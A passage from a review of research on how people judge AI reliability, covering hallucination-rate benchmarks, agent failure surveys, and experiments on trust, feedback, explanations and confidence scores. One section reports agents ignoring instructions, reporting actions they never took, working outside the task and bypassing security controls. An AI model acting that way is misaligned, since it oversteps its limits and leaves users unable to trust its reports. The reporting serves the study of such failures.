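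The negative correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The questions had to make a model fail, so the set leaves out the huge number of questions that are easy for both people and AI. The correlation shows that AI can still fail on a question that is easy for a person, particularly if a picture is involved. It doesn't show that AI generally does worse on easier questions, and it doesn't contradict the 2024 finding. Models also failed on easy questions that altered a well-known puzzle or contained a false premise. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the original puzzle or accepted the false premise.

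A much smaller experiment shows how a network can be accurate on average but wrong on particular inputs. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks on a game in which they see a series of boards and predict the category of the next one. The right prediction depends on a switch. A board turns the switch off if a certain sum on the board is low, turns it on if the sum is high, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The networks weren't given the sums, and they learned to track the relevant one well but not perfectly. Small errors in the sum are harmless for most boards, but near a cut-off they can change the category. Most of the misread boards were near cut-offs. The average error was less than a thirtieth of the pass mark, yet on some specially constructed sequences the predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25, the full difference between the correct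 predictions for "on" and "off". Giving the networks the exact sums removed many of the failures but not all. In Gans's model, errors occur in the gaps between things an AI has learned, whereas here they cluster near cut-offs. Whether large systems fail for either reason is untested.

### Guessing when the answer is out of reach

Factual questions raise a different problem, because the user often can't see any sign of difficulty. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how models behave when they can't answer such questions correctly. The questions cover business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

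wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is calculated only from the questions a model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions and a partial answer or none to the rest. It does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong.

Models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining when they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% at high effort. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, a model with a 4% rate gives about one wrong answer, so fewer than 2% of its answers are wrong. A model with a 59% rate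 gives about 18, so about 20% of its answers are wrong. Someone who has used the first model for a while could reasonably conclude that it declines when it can't answer correctly. If they assumed the same of the second, they would accept its wrong answers too.

A low guessing rate doesn't make a model trustworthy, however. A very small model called LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. If such a model knew the answers to only five questions in 100, it would answer about eight others wrongly. A model can also have both high accuracy and a high guessing rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67. That implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a guessing rate of about 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

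The guessing rate can also change abruptly from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it dropped from 92% to 51% when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Earlier in the year, Google's rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. A user's correct belief about how often an app guesses could therefore have become false overnight, even if they never switched apps.

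Users also can't look up a model's hallucination rate, because companies use that name for different measures. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the stated hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51% for the same model.

In Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures that the AI judge examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The second judge found smaller numbers but the same order. A confident tone therefore means different things from different companies' models. The researchers didn't record how often the models hedged when they were right, so it isn't clear that hedging is a useful warning of error for any of them.

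### Agents that work over many steps

An AI agent carries out a task instead of just answering a question. For example, the patient might ask one to book a clinic appointment and email their employer. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about agents from January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent did delegated work in a way the user didn't expect, and left out simple inability to do the task. They found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 categories. Six of these account for two thirds of the reports:

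| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running after it had stopped making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Used far more time or money than the task needed | 9.1% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |

People post about what annoys or surprises them, so this short list may not be the one a user needs. Mittal and colleagues also showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users, each of whom judged five categories. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had essentially no correlation with how many of these users had experienced it. The most common experiences were agents that gave in to the user against the evidence, flattered or apologised too much, or sounded too certain. Users' memories were also a poor guide. When asked to recall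 a failure before seeing any scenarios, only half described a specific one, and nobody mentioned flattery, although 81% of those later asked about it had experienced it.

Users expected the failures they considered most serious to be the hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61). These included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and reporting work that the agent hadn't done. If the patient's agent reports that it emailed the employer, the report looks the same whether or not it sent the email, so the patient has to check the sent folder. Similarly, one participant, a programmer, always inspected the changes instead of relying on the agent's summary. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and nearly half of the participants were software engineers. Failures that nobody noticed would also be missing from both the posts and the survey.

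Long tasks also give errors more chances to occur. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p* and nothing corrects a mistake, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With 100 steps and a 99% success rate at each, the whole task succeeds only 37% of the time. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, found that models since GPT-4 do somewhat better than this formula predicts, but much worse than people. They measured the length of a task by how long it takes a person, then divided the length completed 80% of the time by the length completed half the time. The ratio is about 0.3 under the formula, about 0.2 for the models and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Mythos completes 16-hour tasks half the time, so it should complete tasks of about three hours 80% of the time.

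### Which regularities last

That ratio is one of the more stable findings, staying at about 0.2 while the length of tasks that models complete half the time grew from four minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Mythos. Users can expect the next model, too, to be less dependable on long tasks than on short ones. But "long" meant minutes a few years ago and means many hours now, so users need an up-to-date figure to apply this rule.

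All 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, from three companies, also did worse on pictures than on text, but the gap varied widely. The consistency score was 8 points lower on pictures for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46 points lower for Claude Fable 5.1. If the gap continues to close, checking what a model reads from a picture will eventually not be worth the effort for low-stakes questions.

Guessing rates are much less stable. They differ more than tenfold between leading models and can fall by 40 points in one update. Complaints about agents are also changing. Over 18 months, the share of Mittal and colleagues' reports that described failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about wasted time and resources grew. Individual failures are the hardest to predict. Several models may fail on the same question, but a user who knows the type of question still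 can't tell which versions of it models will get wrong.

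## Experiments on how people come to believe an AI is reliable

Few users have seen measurements like these, so the patient with the headache has to judge the chatbot's reliability mostly from what they know about how people answer medical questions and how the chatbot has done so far. Researchers have studied what people expect from an AI they have barely used and how those expectations change as they watch it succeed and fail.

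### Judging AI by what people find hard

A person who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add two numbers, and many people seem to expect the same of AI. Projection of human difficulty is the assumption that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether questions that are hard for people are also hard for ChatGPT. They used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the questions right, compared with 67% for the adults. Its success was unrelated to how hard a question was for people, and it failed about one question in five at every level of difficulty.

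Participants in the main experiment each solved ten of the questions. For each question, 222 of them also estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had got it right, and 911 estimated the chance that ChatGPT had. For each extra percentage point of people who failed a question, estimates fell by 0.65 points for a random person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's actual accuracy barely changed. Participants gave ChatGPT roughly a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest.

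Their average estimate for ChatGPT, 80%, was almost exactly right. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was well calibrated overall but had no useful resolution, because it varied with something that didn't affect ChatGPT's success.

The slope for ChatGPT is half as steep as the slope for people, perhaps because participants only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that participants may instead have reasoned about ChatGPT as they would about a person who is very good at maths. Their evidence is that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope for people was −0.35, close to the slope for ChatGPT.

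The flat pattern comes from one old model on one kind of test. The models that Zhou and colleagues studied did better on questions that people found easy, so some projection would be correct for models like those.

Projection also affects how people react to an AI's successes and failures. Dreyfuss and Raux explain this with a model like those used to score school tests. Each test-taker has one level of ability and each question has one level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Failing an easy question is therefore strong evidence of low ability, since an able test-taker would rarely fail it, and solving a hard question is strong evidence of high ability.

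To test whether people reason this way about AI, the researchers showed participants how ChatGPT had done on one question and asked them to revise their estimate of how it would do on another, which was always hard. By their figures, seeing ChatGPT solve a question that 87% of people fail raised the estimate about 13 points more than seeing it solve one that 7% fail. Seeing ChatGPT fail a question that few people fail lowered the estimate only about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one.

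### Expecting an AI to be good or bad at everything

People generalise from only some of the answers they see. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly drawn pairs of questions, they left it unchanged. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, people generalised from mathematics to physics, for example, but not to literature.

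Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. They collected 18,972 responses covering 79 kinds of task. Because they selected the pairs this way, the data can't show how often people generalise in everyday use.

When people do generalise, they can get worse results from a better model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Someone who sees the first model fail at calculus will use it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. Someone who sees the second solve a multivariable problem may assume that it can do all calculus, and will then accept wrong answers.

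They report a similar pattern for real models of the time. When mistakes were serious, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because a few good answers made people overconfident. However, they calculated this from people's predicted beliefs, and participants never decided whether to use a model's answer.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared people's expectations of an AI with their expectations of another person. In the研究 experiment, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a teammate, either a person or a language model. The researchers chose models that scored close to the human teammates on each topic, so a worker with perfect information would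 have expected about the same score from either.

Workers who never saw the real scores expected a person to beat them by 0.8 questions per set and an AI by 3.0. Workers who saw the real scores after every set adjusted their estimates over the first four to six sets and changed them only slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

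The workers also expected an AI's abilities to be more strongly correlated across topics than a person's. When a weak AI scored below their expectations in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where their estimates had already been too low. Over time they noticed some of its strengths and weaknesses, but their estimates for each topic stayed too close to the AI's overall average.

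The workers estimated scores but never had to accept or reject an answer. They also saw results for whole sets of questions, which may be too coarse to show what kinds of questions an AI gets wrong.

### All-or-nothing adoption

If people believe that an AI has a single level of ability, they may use it for everything or for nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux describe a manager who can assign each of two tasks, one easy for people and one hard, to people or to an AI. Suppose the AI is better than people only at the hard task, and the manager tries it on that task first. It does better than people, so the manager concludes that it is more able overall and gives it the easy task too. If it had done worse, the manager would have stopped using it altogether.

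In this model, using the AI for only one task is never stable, even when it is the best choice. Using no AI is always stable, because a manager who never tries it is in what Gans calls an abstention trap.

They then tested this in an experiment in which participants decided 60 times whether a person or an AI should attempt a maths problem, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. Half of the problems were easy for people, who solved them 78% of the time, and half were hard, which people solved 23% of the time. The AI solved 66% of each kind. Participants then made a final, better-paid choice for ten problems of each kind. The best decision was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

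One group worked with an AI named Morgan, which had a human-like logo and appeared to type out its answers. The other group worked with a "black box", which the instructions described without reference to a human. In the Morgan group, 34% of people gave the AI all the problems, compared with 15% in the black box group. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best decision, compared with 73% in the black box group.

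These groups had only 59 and 58 people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but there it did not lead more people to the best decision. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample. The black box also made people expect less of the AI from the start, but the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers accounted for this.

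Giving the AI everything was only a small mistake in this experiment. It would produce 13.2 right answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best decision and 10.1 for refusing to use the AI at all.

### Strange mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied mistakes by a real chatbot, Dewey, which matches each question on the parenting website ParentData.org to a stock of answers that people have checked. When Dewey fails, it usually gives a sound answer to the wrong question. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on which brand of baby food is best. Both answers are useless, but a person is much more likely to make the first mistake than the second.

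They showed 905 current or expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey, three good ones followed by two failures. About half of the parents saw failures that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable misunderstandings. The rest saw stranger failures, in which someone asked the same question in different words and received an equally useless answer. The stranger failures reduced parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more.

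At the end, parents could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of articles. Among those who had seen the stranger failures, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (roughly six people) and 3.3% of the second (roughly 15) used it, so this last result is fragile.

Most of Dewey's answers are useful, so some of these parents probably gave up a good source of advice because of how its mistakes looked. The experiment measured only whether they wanted to use the chatbot, not how well they would have judged its answers, though a reply about baby food is at least easy to recognise as wrong.

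### An experiment in which easy errors made little difference

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more than failures on hard ones. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules gave them a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

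Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But the complexity of the diagrams the tool had failed on made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was designed to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller one.

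Bids also fell by less than the value of using the tool. If the tool kept the same success rate on new diagrams, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five failures in ten. Bids fell by only 6 cents, compared with this 20-cent difference. However, participants may have doubted their own ability to write good instructions or disliked the risk of losing money.

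Despite the apparent conflict, this result may be compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux's. Their participants saw ChatGPT's result on a single question before revising an estimate. In the diagram experiment, everyone saw the same ten tasks, so people who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones. Under projection, the failures should lower their opinion of the tool and the successes should raise it.

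In the simplest of the models used to score school tests, the two effects cancel exactly. The Rasch model gives the chance *p* of success as

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = ability − difficulty

When all test-takers answer the same questions, their estimated ability under this model depends only on how many they got right, not on which ones. Someone who fully projected human difficulty onto the tool could therefore bid the same on average in both conditions.

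Anthis and colleagues suggest a different reason. They distinguish between an AI that fails where people expect it to and one whose failures follow a clear pattern. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it because they know what it can do. In the experiment, the tasks ran roughly from simplest to most complex or the reverse, so both patterns of failure were easy to see. Anthis and colleagues propose testing patterns that are harder to notice, which they expect would reduce use of the AI more.

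The tool's failures on simple diagrams lowered participants' expectations of how useful AI would be to them slightly more than its failures on complex ones did. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues also found that among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five failures on simple diagrams bid less than those who saw five on complex ones. This finding needs to be replicated.

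The average bid also can't show whether people learned where the tool fails, because they could bid less on simple diagrams and more on complex ones and keep the same average. There is therefore stronger evidence that projection distorts what people expect of AI on a particular question than that it makes them use AI too much or too little overall. Correcting projection might help the patient decide which of the chatbot's answers to trust without changing how often they consult it.

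### Learning by trial and error

Bansal and colleagues designed a game to test whether people can learn an AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong, by using it. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin labels each one as defective or not. The player can accept Marvin's label, which earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 if it is wrong, or press a button that always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Whether an object is defective is random, so players can't learn to do the job themselves. They can make money only by learning which objects Marvin gets wrong.

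The researchers hired 25 online workers for each version of the game. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. Even this simple rule was hard for one worker to learn. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to reject Marvin's verdicts on small red circles but kept accepting its verdicts on small blue ones, and lost money several times before learning to reject those too. The worker then accepted a wrong verdict on another small red circle, and only after that treated all small circles the same way.

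This worker made most of their mistakes in about the first 45 rounds. The worker's early rules were too narrow because they included a colour that didn't matter. Players can also make rules that are too broad, and reject Marvin's verdict on every small object.

Players generally improved with practice. They still learned, though less easily, in two versions where Marvin was wrong about 85% or 70% of the objects inside the failure region and right about all those outside it. They learned very little in a version where it was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the region and 15% of those outside it. The share of players who made the best choice stayed near half throughout.

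This is probably partly because an error outside the region makes the correct rule look wrong. Players also had less to gain from the rule. Accepting a verdict outside the region earns an average of only 1 cent when 15% of those verdicts are wrong, compared with 4 cents when all of them are correct, so a cautious player who kept pressing the button lost little.

Bansal and colleagues excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which may make learning look easier than it was. The game is also simpler than most real uses of AI, because objects have only a few visible features and the errors in most versions follow a strict rule. Current chatbots are more like the version players struggled with, because they misread some pictures but not most, and they sometimes make mistakes on text too.

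### When an update moves the error boundary

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a 150-round version of the game to study how updates affect people who have learned where an AI fails. The AI, Marvin, was right 80% of the time in the first half and 85% of the time after an update.

For some players, the update removed errors without adding any. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These players earned more than those whose Marvin was not updated. For other players, the updated Marvin also made errors on objects it had got right before. They earned less than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

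The payoffs help explain this. A player who knows exactly where Marvin fails earns an average of 3.2 cents a round at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%, so the update is worth 15 cents to them over 75 rounds. Accepting a single unexpected wrong verdict costs 16 cents, which cancels the whole benefit.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

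compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

A compatibility score of 1 means the new version makes no new errors. To see what ordinary training produces, the researchers built simple models that predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. They trained each model on 200 examples and then a new version on 5,000. The new version performed better in all six comparisons, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Even at 0.76, the new version made errors on about a quarter of the cases that the old version had got right. Most updates are probably less drastic than a 25-fold increase in training data, so these scores may be unusually low.

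Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing new errors during training. The researchers found that this could make an update more compatible with little loss of accuracy, although full compatibility often reduced accuracy more.

The players in the game learned the result of each decision, so they could notice the new errors and adjust. Without that feedback, a patient who has learned that a chatbot is good on drug interactions could keep trusting it on that topic long after an update has made it worse.

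### Learning with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues tested how much people's reliance on an AI depends on ground-truth feedback, which means learning the right answer after making a decision. Participants answered 30 difficult two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in each of the first four discussions, and an unhelpful one argued for the wrong answer each time. The researchers used the fifth discussion to measure how much participants relied on the adviser by then.

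In the third experiment, which is the clearest test, the researchers randomly chose who would learn the right answer after each discussion. The fifth question was always one that the participant had answered correctly and confidently (95% confidence on average). Both kinds of adviser then argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many participants followed this advice.

| | Helpful adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
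|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, participants were no less likely to follow an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row than one that had been right four times.

With feedback, participants did tell the two advisers apart, but this also made them easier to mislead. Two thirds of those with the helpful adviser gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. They had learned that the adviser was usually right but had no way of knowing when it would be wrong.

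In the first two experiments, participants were unsure about the fifth question. With feedback, 95% followed the helpful adviser and 61% the unhelpful one, so most people still accepted advice from a source they had just seen fail four times. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

Participants seemed to begin with a high level of trust and lose it only when they saw errors. The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. The first time the adviser disagreed with them, 83% of participants followed the AI and 50% followed the person.

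An AI's record also mattered more than a person's. By the last question, 90% of participants followed an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. People may think past performance predicts future performance better for an AI than for a person, which would fit the expectation of consistency that Kelly, Kumar and colleagues found. Jones and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that human advisers often explained even the right answer badly.

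Participants could sometimes recognise bad advice without feedback because they could compare it with what they already knew. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, which also included questions they felt confident about, participants without feedback followed 81% of the right advice that contradicted them and 48% of the wrong advice.

Across all four experiments, an AI had almost no advantage in arguing for the truth when participants were 50% sure of their own answer, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points when they were 90% sure. But rejecting wrong advice on one question didn't make people trust the adviser less on the next. Similarly, the patient may notice the chatbot's mistake about their job or their town and still believe what it tells them about headaches.

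The advisers were told to be as persuasive as possible and were allowed to say false things. Ordinary chatbots don't usually work that way, and none is wrong every time. People also had only five short conversations, so the experiments can't show what they would learn over months of use.

### Feedback in everyday use

In all of these experiments, participants who got feedback received it quickly, so the results don't show what happens when it arrives late. Jones and colleagues argue that delay is common in practice. People may wait months to see how advice about money, diet or careers turns out, and by then many other things have affected the outcome. Some questions, such as how to handle a quarrel, never get a clear answer.

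For example, if the patient's headache goes away after two days, that doesn't show that the chatbot was right, because most headaches go away whatever their cause. If the patient goes to a clinic, they will probably find out more about the cause. If they accept the chatbot's reassurance and stay at home, they may never learn whether it was correct, so they get the least feedback on the answers they rely on most.

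Accurate AI also gives people few errors to learn from. Marvin was wrong about one object in five at the start of the update experiment, but the best models now get about 98% of single tries right even on Humanity's First Exam. At that rate, a user must check 35 answers to have an even chance of finding an error. Someone who checks a random one in ten would need to receive about 350 answers. Working out which kinds of question cause the errors takes far more answers.

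Checking answers catches individual mistakes and gives users some of the feedback they would otherwise lack. How much they learn depends on which answers they check. A patient who checks only advice that sounds doubtful will learn how often their doubts are justified, but not how often the chatbot is wrong when it sounds convincing.

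## Experiments on explanations, confidence signals and warnings

People who rarely learn whether an answer was right have to judge it by what is on the screen. A chatbot can show reasons, links, a confidence level or a warning beside its answer. Any of these would help the patient with the headache if the patient then accepted more right answers or fewer wrong ones. In experiments, many of these additions make people accept more or fewer answers overall, whether the answers are right or wrong.

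### Explanations and the cost of checking

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested whether explanations help people spot an AI's wrong answers, with about 100 online workers in each condition. Some workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered 20 law school admission questions. Each time, an AI about as accurate as the workers gave a recommendation and a confidence score. Some workers also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short written argument for a law question.

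On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation of its answer reached 88%, so the explanation did not improve overall accuracy. It made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when the AI was wrong. This can happen because wrong answers can have plausible explanations. For the law questions, one of the researchers was able to write a plausible argument for every wrong option.

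The researchers also tried showing people the argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their final answers were no more accurate.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps people check the answer. For example, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm, but highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the reviewer liked the film, because the verdict may come at the end.

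Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation didn't let people check the answer, and none showed a gain that clearly came from the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so this pattern fits their theory but doesn't test it independently.

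In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test with mazes. Finding the way out of a large maze takes a long search, but checking whether a drawn route crosses a wall takes much less effort. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct, and a simulated AI named the correct one 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's answer. The other half also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

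In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route made no measurable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In 50 by 50 mazes, it reduced over-reliance, and people chose the correct exit more often. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this difference to effort. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so the route saves little work, but in a large maze it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. In the earlier calculation, this corresponds to a lower *c*, the effort a check takes.

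Two variations support this account. When the AI described its route in words ("left, up, right, up"), people had to trace it themselves, and they accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct maze than when they earned 1 cent.

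In these experiments, every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A chatbot's wrong answer may come with an explanation that contains no mistake. The chatbot may correctly tell the patient that a tension headache often feels like a tight band around the head, even if this patient's headache has another cause. Fok and Weld describe a maze problem that is closer to this case, in which people must work out which of three exits is nearest. They expect that highlighting one route would not help much, because people would need to see all three. Similarly, reasons for one diagnosis don't rule out the others.

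### Reasons, sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied the supporting details that chatbots usually add to an answer. They asked 308 US adults eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered each question and was right half of the time. Its answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants never learned which answers were right.

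The table shows how often their final answer matched Theta's. The last column, calculated from these averages, is the sensitivity *d′*, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

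The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of both, and Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. But people who saw links to sources accepted 6 percentage points more of the right answers and 10 points fewer of the wrong ones.

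However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway, which could explain some of the difference.

Some participants said that an answer was more credible simply because it had links. That did little harm here, because the links were all real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer more convincing without giving people any way to check it.

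Users did best with links alone when Theta was wrong, and with links plus an explanation when it was right. If people kept accepting answers at the rates in the table, they would get more right answers overall with the combination than with links alone once the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. Current chatbots do much better than that on most ordinary questions. An explanation can therefore raise a user's accuracy while making them accept more of the chatbot's errors, which is a bad tradeoff if the errors are dangerous.

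Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. One contained both the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil and the figures 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so a contradiction was a reliable sign of error in this experiment, but most people missed it or accepted the answer anyway. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

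### What the model knows and what users can tell

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers carry some information about whether it is right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information the text conveys. Participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all older models, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

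The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities using a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the people scored about 0.6. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so these errors were more common than in ordinary use.

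In a second experiment, the models' answers included the wording "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People trusted answers more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted answers with long explanations most and those with no explanation least. But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be chance.

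Length is therefore a misleading cue, and fluency probably is too. Kim and colleagues argue that people who lack time or knowledge judge an explanation by surface features such as how well it reads, and chatbots write well whether or not they are right. A long, well-organised reply about headaches may reassure the patient more than a short one without being more likely to be correct.

To estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its actual confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the two matched. People's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

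On the multiple-choice questions, however, participants' own final answers did not become more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but usually had no better one. Across these experiments, when people changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A confidence signal is more useful to someone who can do something other than guess, such as a patient who can call a nurse line when a chatbot says it is unsure whether a headache is serious.

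Kelly and colleagues found that different companies' models vary in how often they express doubt when they are wrong, so users can't assume that a chatbot's wording already works this way.

### Learning to correct a misleading confidence score

A chatbot could show a numerical confidence score instead, but the score might be systematically too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied whether people can learn to correct for this. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants watched moving dots for one second. They then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence score, judged whether the answer was right, and received feedback. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

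Li and Steyvers assigned each participant to one of four kinds of score. The AI was right half the time, and the table shows how often participants judged it correctly.

| Confidence scores | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high scores meant errors | 42% | 69% |

Within 50 rounds, people adjusted for scores that were too high or too low, but the reversed scores were much harder to adjust for. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people who saw reversed scores judged the AI correctly no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

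Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI reports confidence *c*, a person believes it is right with probability *v*, where

log[*v*/(1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* log[*c*/(1 − *c*)]

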